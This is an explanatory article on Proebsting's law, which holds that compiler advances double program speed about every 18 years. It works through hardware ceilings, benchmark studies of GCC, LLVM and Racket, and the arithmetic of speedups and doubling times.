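# Proebsting's law and the historical returns to automated code optimization

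## What code optimization can gain, and three ways the gains can run out

Code optimization is the rewriting of a program so that it does the same work in less time. Programmers do some of it by hand and software does the rest, mostly compilers, which translate what people write into the instructions a processor runs. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs only every 18 years, or about 4% a year. This estimate is now called Proebsting's law. Other optimizers include autotuners, which generate many versions of a routine and keep the fastest, and more recently language models that write the fast version themselves. Whether these can beat Proebsting's rate for long depends on how much slower ordinary code runs than the machine allows, and on whether that gap reopens after someone closes it.

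### Why one computation can run at many speeds

A compiler can choose among many sequences of instructions that give the same result. It can delete calculations whose results nothing uses, replace a call to a short function with the function's body, or restructure a loop. The user controls how much the compiler optimizes by choosing an optimization level. In the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), the default is -O0, which turns off nearly all optimization so that programs compile quickly and are easy to debug. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, -O1 adds the optimizations that take little compile time, -O2 adds nearly all the others that do not trade size for speed, and -O3 adds more, such as exchanging the order of nested loops. Higher levels usually produce faster programs, though GCC's *Optimization Levels* warns that -O3 often produces larger programs that may run more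 slowly than those from -O2.

Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, works through one example of how much code optimization can gain. The example multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, on a server with 18 processor cores.

| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Share of the machine's peak arithmetic rate |
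|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| C, loops in a better order | 178 | 0.09% |
| The same, compiled at -O2 | 54.6 | 0.3% |
| Spread over all 18 cores | 3.04 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks that suit the caches | 1.30 | 12.6% |
| Compiler told to use the chip's vector instructions | 0.70 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand, with other tuning | 0.39 | 41.7% |
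| Intel's own math library | 0.41 | 40.1% |

The first gains come from the choice of language. Standard Python interprets a program statement by statement as it runs, while a C compiler translates the program to machine code beforehand. Most of the remaining gain comes from moving data less and doing more operations at once.

Data movement explains why the order of the loops matters. A processor fetches memory in contiguous blocks and keeps recent ones in a cache, which is a small, fast memory. On this server, one block holds eight numbers. A loop that moves along the rows of a matrix uses all eight, while one that moves down the columns uses only one before fetching another block. The three loops of the C program can be nested in any of six orders, all correct, and Chen's timings for them range from 178 to 3,057 seconds. In the slowest orders, 15.4% of memory accesses missed the largest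 cache, compared with 1.0% in the fastest.

Parallelism comes in two forms here. Spreading the loop over 18 cores made it almost 18 times faster, though a different choice of loops to spread took 532 seconds, much longer than one core alone. Within each core, vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

The compiler contributed a factor of only about 6 to the total speedup of more than 50,000. Going from -O0 to -O2 made the program 3.25 times as fast, though -O3 was slightly slower than -O2, and the switches for vector instructions brought a further factor of 1.87. The rest came from people choosing the language, reordering the loops and dividing up the work. Chen adds that matrix multiplication is an exception and that most programs have less room for improvement.

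A small routine of this kind is called a kernel. Optimizers are most useful on kernels because these few lines of code account for much of a program's running time.

### Measuring a gain

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, for the same work on the same machine. It depends heavily on the baseline, the code used for the old time. Chen's hand-tuned version has a speedup of about 53,000 over Python, about 140 over the C program at -O2, and about 1.05 over Intel's library. Only the last figure indicates whether the tuning improved on what people could already get, so the fair baseline for an optimizer is the best code available at the time.

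Utilization, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a kernel reaches. It needs no baseline, but it can mislead in its own way, which the next part discusses.

To compare gains made over different spans of time, one can convert them to a doubling time, the number of years that a twofold speedup would take at a constant rate. For a speedup S over t years,

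doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln S.

A doubling time assumes a constant rate of improvement. If the rate varies, the doubling time depends on which years are measured. Suppose an optimizer makes a program 2.1 times faster in its first year and never improves it again. The doubling time is just under a year when measured over that first year, but more than nine years when measured over ten. So a doubling time is hard to interpret without its span of years, and a short one may describe a burst of improvement that has already ended.

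### The hardware ceiling

No rewriting gets past the chip itself. The hardware ceiling is the fastest that a given computation can run on a given chip, and the usual rule for finding it comes from Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*. A processor performs only so many operations per second, and its memory delivers only so many bytes per second. A kernel has to live within both limits, so

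attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Operations per byte here means the arithmetic the kernel does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The rule's graph is a slope that meets a flat top, hence the name. Kernels under the slope are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not help them, while those under the flat part are compute-bound.

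The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sells for AI work. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives its peak as 989 trillion operations per second for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A kernel therefore needs about 295 operations per byte (989 divided by 3.35) before arithmetic becomes the limit. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every six bytes (two numbers in, one out), so its ceiling is below 0.1% of peak. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices allows more than 1,300 operations per byte if each matrix crosses the memory bus once, so its ceiling is the full peak.

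Utilization can be misleading, because a list-adding kernel at 0.05% of peak is nearly as fast as it can be, while a matrix multiplication at 40% could more than double its speed. *CUDABench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code written by language models, avoids this problem by dividing a kernel's achieved rate by the attainable rate from the roofline rule.

The rule tends to set the limit too high. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, note that a simple roofline can greatly overestimate what is achievable for operations that reuse little of their data, and they use tighter bounds that account for the size of on-chip memory. Other parts of the chip can be the bottleneck too. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each word of a text to the others, needs two matrix multiplications with exponentials in between. Shah and colleagues calculate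 that in a typical case there are 512 times as many matrix operations as exponentials, but the H100 computes exponentials 256 times more slowly, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. A kernel that does the two in turn cannot exceed 67% utilization, even if the roofline allows more. To go higher, it has to run them at the same time.

A ceiling also applies only to one particular computation. Merging two steps into a single kernel keeps the intermediate result out of main memory, which raises the operations per byte and therefore the ceiling of a memory-bound kernel. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak rate for matrix multiplication, at some risk to accuracy. An optimizer that makes such changes can appear to have beaten the limit when it has changed the problem.

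### A worked example

Shah and colleagues report that FlashAttention-2, a compute-bound attention kernel, runs at 35% of peak on the H100. Rewriting it can therefore speed it up by at most 100/35, or 2.9×. Their own rewrite, FlashAttention-3, reached 75% of peak at its best, which corresponds to a speedup of 75/35, or 2.1×. The speedups they measured over FlashAttention-2 ranged from 1.5× to 2.0×. The practical limit is probably lower than 2.9×, since they report that well-tuned matrix multiplication gets 80–90% of peak on this chip, which would cap the gain at 2.3× to 2.6×.

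The user runs a whole program, though, and the kernel is only part of it. Amdahl's law gives the effect. If a kernel takes a share p of the program's time and becomes s times faster, then

speedup of the program = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

With p at 40% and s at 2.1, the program runs about 1.27 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the program would run only 1.67 times as fast. Further work on the kernel brings smaller returns because, after the rewrite, the kernel takes about 24% of the shorter running time. Pushing it from 75% to 100% would speed up the program by just 6%. If the rewrite took two years, the doubling time is 1.8 years for the kernel and 5.8 years for the program. This explains some of the gap between large speedups in kernels and slow progress in whole programs.

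Now suppose a new chip has twice the peak rate, but the tuned kernel reaches only 35% of it. If the old chip's peak is 100, the kernel ran at 75 there and runs at 70 on the new one, slightly slower despite the doubled peak. Retuning it to 75% raises its speed to 150, another 2.1× gain. The two gains do not compound into a 4.4-fold rise in utilization, which is 75% after each of them. The second gain gives the user the doubling in speed that the new hardware offered.

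The fall back to exactly 35% is invented, but new hardware can make an optimized kernel less efficient in this way. FlashAttention-2 did poorly on the H100 partly because it used instructions meant for the previous generation of chips. More fundamentally, Shah and colleagues argue, its design made no explicit use of the new chip's ability to overlap different kinds of work. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), which describes attention kernels for low-precision numbers, Nvidia's later B200 multiplies matrices roughly twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster. By the arithmetic above, exponentials that took half as long as the multiplications now take about as long, so a kernel built around the old ratio has a different bottleneck.

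A new chip does not create room for further optimization in every kernel. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor the X4, which had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate on the same memory bandwidth. The point at which arithmetic becomes the limit moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A kernel below 1.0 was memory-bound on both chips, so its performance ceiling stayed the same and an optimizer had almost nothing new to gain on the X4.

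### Three kinds of saturation

Suppose an autotuner works on the kernel at 35%. A few hundred trials bring it to 55%, and the next few thousand add one percentage point. This is search saturation, where further trials on one kernel and one machine bring little more speed. The chip may be capable of much more, but either the optimizer's search space (the set of program versions it can consider) does not contain the code needed to reach that speed, or the search method fails to find it. A person or program that can consider more versions could improve the kernel further.

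If the autotuner had reached 90% of the hardware ceiling, more choice would hardly help because little speed would be left to gain (ceiling saturation).

On a graph of speed against trials, both look like the same curve, which rises and then flattens. Only an estimate of the ceiling can distinguish them, and sometimes even that leaves doubt. Chen's hand-tuned matrix multiplication stopped at 42% of peak and Intel's library at 40%, although by the roofline rule this computation could reach nearly 100%. Both efforts may have missed something, or the nominal peak may be a rate that no real code sustains on that server, and the timings can't show which.

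Generational saturation sets in when new chips and workloads no longer open gaps for the optimizer to close. The next chip arrives, and the tuned kernel runs at 75% of peak from the first day. Of the three kinds of saturation, only this one would make automated optimization a one-off gain. Search saturation ends progress on one kernel until somebody widens the search, and ceiling saturation ends it until the chip or the computation changes. If chips and computations keep changing in ways that leave old code behind, the optimizer can gain another 2.1× each time. The gaps could also reopen but shrink, say from 2.1× to 1.5× to 1.2×, so that the gains fade out over several generations.

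Lin and colleagues think generational saturation is far off. They argue that each GPU generation adds features that kernels must exploit, that new AI model designs include operations that need their own kernels, and that manual work cannot keep up with both indefinitely. But they work for a company that sells those features, and their benchmark deliberately includes kernels expected to need them, so it cannot show how often ordinary code falls behind.

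The history of earlier optimizers is a better guide, and four questions matter for each of them. What could it search? How much did it gain over the best code of its day, rather than over a convenient baseline? How did its gains flatten, and how far below the ceiling? Did rerunning it on the next hardware close the new gap, or did people have to rebuild it first? An autotuner that can't generate a new chip's instructions reaches search saturation on that chip almost at once, however large the gap, and further gains then depend on human work.

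## Where the 18-year figure comes from

Proebsting based the 18-year figure on two assumed numbers, not a measurement. On his web page, he published the law in a short text that gives these numbers and describes how to test it. Confabulator's blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reproduces the text.

Proebsting's method is to compile some benchmark programs with a good optimizing compiler, with and without optimization, and compare their running times. The ratio of the two times is the total speedup that compiler optimization has contributed to those programs. Proebsting assumed that this ratio is about 4 for typical real-world applications, and that people had worked on compiler optimization for about 36 years. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so speed doubled every 18 years. This means that speeds grow by a factor of 1.039 each year (the 36th root of 4), a gain of about 4%.

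The 18-year figure is partly a joke. It echoes the popular version of Moore's law, in which hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. According to Scott's University of Virginia technical report *On Proebsting's Law* (2001), Proebsting picked the fourfold speedup and the 36 years so that they would give 18. The web page *Yannis's Law*, which proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years, describes Proebsting's law as meant "to provoke, rather than predict".

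Proebsting was serious about the conclusion, though. By his figures, hardware was getting about 60% faster a year, which would make it about 4,700 times faster over the 18 years compilers take to double a program's speed. He called the contribution of optimization work marginal and suggested that programming-language researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity.

Proebsting went further four years later in *Disruptive Programming Language Technologies* (2002), a talk he gave while managing a research group at Microsoft. He named faster programs through compiler optimization as the least important open problem in his field, because Moore's law suffices and algorithms and design make the big difference. He challenged the audience to name one significant software product that had needed compiler optimization to be viable. He thought the most important problem was helping people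 write programs correctly, quickly and easily, even if the programs ran somewhat slower. He proposed, among other things, that languages record every function call so that programmers could trace a crash afterwards, and he acknowledged that this would slow every program down.

The hardware part of this argument is dated. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, remark that the allusion to Moore's law was funnier when hardware brought massive speed increases every year. A yearly gain of 4% is negligible beside 60%, but less so beside the smaller hardware gains of later years. Proebsting left it to others to check whether compilers really delivered 4%.

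### Scott's experiment

Scott followed Proebsting's procedure, running SPEC95, a set of benchmark programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), on a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. Eight of the programs, including the GCC compiler and a Perl interpreter, mostly handle integers. The others are scientific programs in Fortran that mostly do floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts).

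He timed the unoptimized versions himself at -O0, averaging three runs of each. For the optimized versions he used the scores that the manufacturer, Digital, had published for a nearly identical machine, reasoning that a vendor will look for the settings that show its system at its best. Digital's results for the floating-point programs, which SPEC (1997) published, support this reasoning. Its engineers ran the programs through KAP, a preprocessor that restructures loops, and chose separate compiler switches for each one. The separate switches made the suite 7% faster overall than a single setting for all programs, and made one program, swim, 32% faster. Another, fpppp, ran best at -O2, although every other program used -O5.

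The integer programs ran 2.4 to 5.0 times as fast with optimization as without it, with an average of 3.3. The floating-point programs ran 3.5 to 17.3 times as fast, with an average of 8.1. Scott dated the start of research on optimizing compilers to 1955, so he spread these gains over 45 years. That gave him 2.8% a year for integer programs, or 3.6% if useful research began only in the mid-1960s. For floating-point programs he reported a doubling every 16 years, which he put at 4.9% a year. He concluded that the law is probably true and that the situation is somewhat worse than Proebsting supposed, since ordinary integer programs fell short of the assumed factor of 4.

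### Checking the averages

The floating-point figures are inconsistent. A doubling every 16 years is 4.4% a year, not 4.9%, and an average ratio of 8.1 over 45 years would mean a doubling every 15 years. The geometric mean of the nine ratios is 6.9, which does give a doubling every 16 years, so Scott may have calculated the doubling time from the geometric mean but printed a different average.

The geometric mean of n ratios is the nth root of their product. It is the better average here because doubling time depends on the logarithm of the speedup. A program with a ratio of 16 has gained four doublings and one with a ratio of 4 has gained two, so their average gain is three doublings, or a factor of 8. The ordinary mean of 16 and 4 is 10, which gives the larger ratio too much weight. SPEC also uses geometric means to combine the scores of its programs.

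| Case | Ratio | Years | Doubling time (years) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumptions | 4 | 36 | 18 | 3.9% |
| Scott, integer, from 1955 | 3.3 | 45 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Integer, from the mid-1960s | 3.3 | 35 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Floating-point, ordinary mean | 8.1 | 45 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Floating-point, geometric mean | 6.9 | 45 | 16 | 4.4% |
| Floating-point, geometric mean without mgrid and applu | 5.3 | 45 | 19 | 3.8% |

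Two programs, mgrid and applu, account for much of the floating-point result. Their ratios are 16.9 and 17.3, while no other program has a ratio above 9.0. Without them, the doubling time rises to 19 years, about what Proebsting guessed.

Scott's table also omits wave5, one of the ten floating-point programs in SPEC95. He gives no reason, and the vendor reported scores for all ten. If wave5's ratio were within the range of the other nine, the geometric mean would be between 6.4 and 7.5, so the omission affects the mean less than mgrid and applu do.

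### What the ratio fails to measure

Better arithmetic would not fix the method's main weakness, which is its use of unoptimized code as the baseline. Lopes and Regehr call comparing optimized with unoptimized code an obvious but wrong way to examine the law, since "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Each compiler's developers decide which optimizations stay on at -O0.

Scott knew that even at -O0, Digital's C compiler replaced short runs of instructions with more efficient ones (peephole optimization) and chose instructions by their estimated efficiency. He cited a 1992 paper that Proebsting co-wrote as an example of a technique that can be present in "unoptimized" code. Such techniques speed up the unoptimized programs and shrink the measured ratio, so the experiment understates what compilers have gained. Scott answered that the basic ideas are old, since peephole optimization was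 in the literature by 1965 and sophisticated ways of generating code for expressions go back to the late 1950s. This is a fair defence of his 3.6% figure, which counts only progress since the mid-1960s. It is a weaker defence of the 2.8% figure, which counts from 1955 and so should include the gains from those early techniques.

Code compiled at -O0 has also become faster since then. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) compiled one test program with several versions of GCC. Its running time at -O0 fell by about 7% between version 5 and version 14, a span of nine years. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, tested three routines compiled at -O0 with LLVM, another widely used compiler. They took 3% to 11% less time with a 2020 version than with one from 2010.

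This kind of improvement can make compilers look worse. If a program takes 100 seconds unoptimized and 30 seconds optimized, the ratio is 3.3. If a new compiler cuts those times to 70 and 28 seconds, both versions run faster, but the ratio drops to 2.5. A compiler team could also raise its ratio by making -O0 code slower, without speeding up optimized code.

The floating-point ratios also mix the effect of optimization with the difference between two compilers, because Scott compiled the unoptimized versions with the GNU Fortran compiler, while the optimized scores came from Digital's own Fortran compiler and KAP. The ratios are too high if Digital's compiler would have produced faster code at -O0 than GNU's. Scott did not report results for Digital's Fortran compiler at -O0, so the change of compiler could account for much of the factor of 17 for mgrid and applu. The integer average of 3.3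 is more trustworthy than the floating-point average because he used the vendor's compiler at -O0 for the integer programs.

He also considered whether one benchmark suite and one vendor's compiler can represent the field. He argued that SPEC95 covers a wide variety of programs and that vendors adopt the best research ideas because they want good scores. The claim about vendors seems right for a benchmark as prominent as SPEC95, but the same incentive can lead a vendor to tune its compiler switches for each benchmark and so get more out of its compiler than most users do.

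The method also misses the work that keeps compilers up to date with new machines. All the timings in the experiment come from one model of workstation. When a chip arrives with new instructions or different caches, compiler writers have to add support for them. If they do this well, optimized code is still about four times as fast as unoptimized code, so the ratio shows no progress. Similarly, the retuned attention kernel in the earlier worked example ran at 75% of peak on both chips. Users would credit the whole gain to the hardware, although part of it depended on the compiler.

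A doubling time assumes a constant rate, which even a perfectly accurate ratio could not confirm. Compilers might have reached a factor of 3 by 1975 and then crept from 3 to 4 by 1998, giving a doubling time of about 55 years after 1975. Lopes and Regehr judge that 4% a year probably overstates the gains from compiler optimization, but they do not measure it.

### The same calculation with a 2025 compiler

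da Silva and colleagues provide the numbers for a repeat of Proebsting's calculation, although they had another purpose. They built BenchGen, a tool that writes artificial benchmark programs by applying rewriting rules over and over. To see whether these programs respond to optimization as real ones do, they compared them with SPEC CPU2017, a successor to SPEC95. They took the 28 programs in that suite that clang 20.1, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, is able to compile, and counted the processor cycles each needed at four optimization levels on an Intel Xeon server.

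| | -O0 | -O1 | -O2 | -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cycles (billions) | 563 | 243 | 237 | 230 |
| Speedup over -O0 | 1 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Nearly all of the gain comes at -O1, and the two higher levels together add only about 5%.

Proebsting's 36-year period began in about 1962. Over the 63 years from then to 2025, a ratio of 2.44 gives a doubling time of 49 years, or 1.4% a year. With Scott's starting date of 1955, the doubling time is 54 years. The ratio measured in 2001 was higher, at 3.3 or more, but the drop to 2.44 doesn't show that compilers have got worse, because almost everything about the two experiments differs and most of the differences lower the newer ratio.

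The averaging method probably does not explain the difference. The 2.44 is a ratio of mean cycles, which gives long-running programs more weight, whereas Scott averaged the ratios of separate programs. But when his floating-point scores are converted back into seconds using SPEC's reference times, the nine programs take about 12,400 seconds unoptimized and 1,520 seconds optimized, which is again a ratio of about 8.1.

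The choice of programs matters more. Clang does not compile Fortran, so the newer set leaves out the language in which Scott found his largest ratios. Even with the same language and compiler, da Silva and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.80 on four BenchGen programs and 1.98 on four from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. Proportionally, that difference is slightly larger than the one between Scott's 3.3 for integer programs and the new 2.44.

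Digital's engineers also tuned the compiler switches for each program's optimized build, while the newer figures come from the standard optimization levels. These levels can miss available speedups, as they did in Chen's matrix multiplication.

Newer processors have probably reduced the penalty for running unoptimized code. The 2015 Computational Complexity blog post *moores law of code optimization* includes, among replies to Proebsting's law, the point that some code optimizations eventually go into the hardware. The Alpha in Scott's workstation issued instructions in the order the compiler had placed them, so a badly placed instruction could delay those after it, whereas the Xeon can reorder instructions as it runs. Unoptimized code typically keeps its variables in memory and fetches them again for each use, and a processor that can execute other instructions during those fetches loses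 less time. This lowers the ratio without any change in the compiler.

The speed of -O0 code has also drifted. If unoptimized code had improved since 1962 at the pace of GCC's 7% in nine years, it would now be about 1.7 times as fast. Multiplying that by 2.44 gives a total gain of about 4 times and a doubling time of 31 years instead of 49. The 7% comes from a single generated program, so this is only an illustration, but a drift too slow for most users to notice would be enough to hide a large part of compilers' gains.

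A sound test would keep the programs and the machine fixed and change only the compiler. Lopes and Regehr consider this easy over a few years but difficult over longer periods, because the compiler must support the same platform and benchmarks throughout.

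## The same programs under successive compilers

Several people have built the same programs with an old compiler and with newer ones, then timed the programs on one machine. These comparisons cover spans of one to 17 years. All the builds are optimized, so nobody has to decide what counts as unoptimized code. For established compilers, most results imply that compiler improvements take well over 18 years to double program speed.

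The doubling times here are based on the time between the first releases of the older and newer version series, because later point releases mostly fix bugs. GCC 4.0.4, for example, is dated to 2005, when GCC 4.0 came out.

### Two decades of GCC

Vladimir Makarov, a GCC developer at Red Hat, timed successive GCC releases on SPEC2000, the suite that replaced SPEC95. He ran the 32-bit programs on a Pentium 4 and the 64-bit ones on a Core i7 (*New GCC releases comparison and comparison of GCC4.4 and LLVM2.5 on SPEC2000*, 2009). Derek Jones analysed the data in *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012), a post on his blog Shape of Code.

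Jones converted each program's score into a percentage change from the oldest version. He then fitted a straight line through the releases, with a separate starting level for each program, so the slope is the typical gain per release. For the 12 integer programs, the slope was 0.6 percentage points in the 32-bit series (GCC 3.2 to 4.5) and 1.4 points in the 64-bit series (GCC 4.0 to 4.5). The total gain was about 5% over just under eight years in the 32-bit series and 7% over five years in the 64-bit series. At those rates, scores would double in about 110 and 51 years, respectively.

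Four floating-point programs written in C did much better in the 32-bit series, gaining 12 points per release, with a standard error of 5 points. At that rate, their speed would double in about eight years. But in the 64-bit series they gained only 1.4 points per release.

Progress was uneven too. The compression program gzip scored 933 under GCC 3.2.3 and 955 under GCC 4.5.0, but in between it rose to 957, dropped to 922 and reached 969. Makarov ran each program only once, so some of this movement is noise.

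Jones concluded that either GCC's new optimizations had made no significant difference since 2003, or SPEC programs compiled at -O2 and -O3 no longer measured them reliably. Some of his readers argued that the test was unfair because tuning for a Pentium 4 kept later versions of GCC from using the vector instructions of newer chips.

Makarov (2014) answered part of this objection in *The importance of using a fresh version of GCC* by testing each version with the best options it had for an Intel Haswell processor. From GCC 4.2 to 4.8, a span of almost six years, the 64-bit scores rose by 10% for integer code and 21% for floating-point code, and the 32-bit scores rose by 21% and 27%. So the objection matters a good deal for floating-point code, where these gains imply that performance doubles in 17 to 22 years. It matters less for 64-bit integer code, which gained about 1.7% a year with the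 best options, compared with 1.4% at the standard levels. Part of the gain reflects support for new hardware, since GCC 4.2's closest setting was for a chip from 2004.

Newer versions of GCC do not clearly produce faster code. In *GCC 8 Through GCC 11 Stable Plus GCC 12 Compiler Benchmarks*, Larabel (2021) compared the releases from 2018 onwards on one Intel workstation with the same flags. Some of the 140 tests got faster and others slower, and Phoronix described the geometric mean as "fairly flat".

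The program that da Silva and colleagues generated with BenchGen sped up much more. Its running time at -O3 fell by 27% over the nine years from GCC 5 to GCC 14, a speedup of 1.37×. At that rate, its speed would double in about 20 years. At -O1 it fell by 32%, and at -Og, a level meant for debugging, by 47%. Compiling took about 42% longer with version 14 than with version 5.

This is the only multi-year result at a standard optimization level that comes close to Proebsting's figure, and it comes from a single artificial program. BenchGen builds its programs by repeating a few templates, such as a loop that searches an array. If a new version of GCC translates one template better, the improvement appears throughout the program. Real programs are more varied, so the same improvement would usually have a smaller effect on them.

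### LLVM from 2010 to 2026

In the 2022 blog post *On Proebsting's Law*, Arseny Kapoulkine compared LLVM 2.7 (April 2010) with LLVM 11 (2020). He chose 2.7 because it was the first release whose compiler could handle C++. He used each version to compile meshoptimizer, a library that prepares 3D models for graphics hardware. He built the surrounding demo program with a modern compiler both times, so that only the library's compiled code differed.

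Kapoulkine timed 12 routines at -O2, and ten ran faster with LLVM 11. The largest improvement cut running time by 26%, while the other two routines took 4–5% longer. The geometric mean speedup was 1.13× over ten and a half years, which gives a doubling time of about 60 years. Compiling took 2.2 times as long. Kapoulkine suggested rewording the law to a doubling every 50 years, "And The Interval Keeps Growing". He also warned that he had spent only an evening on the test and that the library's code was already carefully tuned, which may have left the compiler less to improve.

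A larger test comes from academic researchers who posted their results on LLVM's forum as *Performance Regression in LLVM*. They built eight SPEC CPU2017 programs with seven versions of clang, from 8 to 20, and took the median of five runs on one Intel Xeon server. Version 8 came out in March 2019 and version 20 in March 2025. The researchers gave a speedup for each program, from which one can calculate the geometric means at -O3:

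| Clang version | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight programs | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Without x264 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The gain of 11% in six years implies a doubling time of 39 years. More than half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from x264, a video encoder that became 1.58 times as fast. Without x264, the gain is 6% and the doubling time is 72 years. Most of that 6% had appeared by version 10.

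The end point also affects the estimate. The researchers originally stopped at version 18, where the average for all eight programs gives a doubling time of 63 years.

When other LLVM developers questioned how well SPEC represents real software, the researchers compiled clang 12 with each of the seven compiler versions and timed each build on a large compilation job. The job took 480 seconds with the build from clang 8 and 472 seconds with the build from clang 20. This is a gain of less than 2% in six years. At that rate, the speed would double in about 240 years.

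The newest comparison covers only about a year. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* (2026) reports tests of LLVM 20 and LLVM 22 on SPEC CPU 2026, using machines with Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors. With one copy of each program running, the average gain was 3.9–5.9% for integer programs and 1.5–6.9% for floating-point programs. With the whole chip busy, the largest average gain was 7.9%, for floating-point programs on the Nvidia machine.

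Most of the integer programs hardly changed, although these figures seem to support Proebsting or even suggest that he was too pessimistic. A steady 3.9% a year is enough to double speed in 18 years. The average rose mainly because of Stockfish, a chess engine, and sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data. Sealcrypto gained 63% on the Intel machine, 90% on the AMD machine and 129% on the Nvidia machine. A 63% gain in one program out of fifteen raises the geometric mean by 3.3% even if the other fourteen stay the same.

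### A compiler that was catching up

Racket, a language descended from Scheme, shows the fastest progress in any of these tests. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (samth, 2021) compares the January 2004 version with one from February 2021, using a program that draws the Mandelbrot set. The time fell from 18.6 seconds to 1.2, a speedup of 15.7×, or a doubling every 4.3 years. When the program used language features added since 2004, including parallelism, the speedup was 148.6×.

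This one program is weak evidence of how fast the best compilers improve. The old Racket interpreted its programs, and its developers later replaced most of the implementation, which now relies on the Chez Scheme compiler. Chez Scheme dates from the 1980s, so much of Racket's speedup had long been available elsewhere. The speedup is also about as large as the 18× speedup from interpreted Python to unoptimized C in Chen's matrix multiplication. A language can make such a step only once, when it moves from an interpreter to a good compiler.

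### The implied doubling times

| Compilers | Years | Programs | Speedup | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5, 32-bit | 7.7 | 12 integer programs from SPEC2000, Pentium 4 | 1.05 | 110 |
| GCC 4.0 to 4.5, 64-bit | 5 | The same 12, Core i7 | 1.07 | 51 |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8, best options | 5.9 | SPEC2000 integer, Haswell | 1.10 (64-bit), 1.21 (32-bit) | 41, 22 |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8, best options | 5.9 | SPEC2000 floating-point, Haswell | 1.21 (64-bit), 1.27 (32-bit) | 22, 17 |
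| GCC 5 to 14, -O3 | 9 | One generated program, Xeon | 1.37 | 20 |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11, -O2 | 10.5 | 12 routines for 3D models, one PC | 1.13 | 60 |
| Clang 8 to 20, -O3 | 6 | Eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, Xeon | 1.11 | 39 |
| Clang 8 to 20, -O3 | 6 | The same without x264 | 1.06 | 72 |
| Clang 8 to 20 | 6 | Clang 12 | 1.02 | 240 |
| LLVM 20 to 22 | 1 | SPEC CPU 2026 integer, three machines | 1.04–1.06 | 12–18 |
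| LLVM 20 to 22 | 1 | SPEC CPU 2026 floating-point, three machines | 1.02–1.07 | 10–47 |
| Racket 2004 to 2021 | 17 | One program, Core i7 | 15.7 | 4.3 |

The LLVM 20 to 22 rows are for one copy of each program. The long doubling times show that the gain was small, but they are imprecise, because an error of one percentage point in a 5% gain changes them by 20 years or more.

### Why most programs stand still while a few jump

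In nearly all of these tests, most programs gain a few percent or nothing, and one or two gain a great deal. *spec2k comparison of gcc 4.1 and 4.2 on AMD K8* (Belyshev, 2007) is an unusually clear example because Belyshev ran each of the 26 SPEC2000 programs three times and reported the uncertainty. With GCC 4.2, the program galgel ran 82% faster (±1.7 points). No other program gained more than 7%, and Belyshev considered nearly all the other differences close to noise.

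Stockfish, a chess program in SPEC CPU 2026, evaluates positions with a small neural network that multiplies signed 8-bit weights by unsigned 8-bit inputs. With basic vector instructions, the compiler must first widen both to 16 bits. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (jia.je, 2026) compares the machine code. GCC 14 shifted each input by 128 to make it signed, then needed extra instructions to correct the sum. GCC 15 pads the unsigned inputs with zeros instead. That change to one loop cut the time for one of the benchmark's three workloads from 77 seconds to 49.

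The other case is a multiplication. Stockfish looks up positions in a table using the upper half of the 128-bit product of two 64-bit numbers. C has no standard type for a 128-bit number, so portable code splits each factor into two 32-bit halves. With T = 2³², x = x₁T + x₀ and y = y₁T + y₀,

xy = x₁y₁T² + (x₁y₀ + x₀y₁)T + x₀y₀.

This takes four multiplications, plus additions and shifts to carry digits into the upper half, but the processor can compute the whole product with one instruction. *Match long high-half multiply* (Zheng, 2025), a message from the review of a change to LLVM, quotes this algebra from the code that recognizes the pattern. According to jia.je, LLVM 22 replaces the pattern with the single instruction, whereas GCC 14 keeps every step as written.

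The same change might explain sealcrypto's jump, because sealcrypto uses homomorphic encryption, which depends heavily on multiplying large numbers. This is only a guess, and ServeTheHome could not identify which of LLVM's many changes was responsible.

Such a gain comes when developers improve how a compiler handles a particular pattern of code. Programs full of that pattern speed up all at once, while programs without it gain nothing. Each pattern produces this jump only once, so a program such as sealcrypto that has doubled its speed is no more likely than any other to double it again next year.

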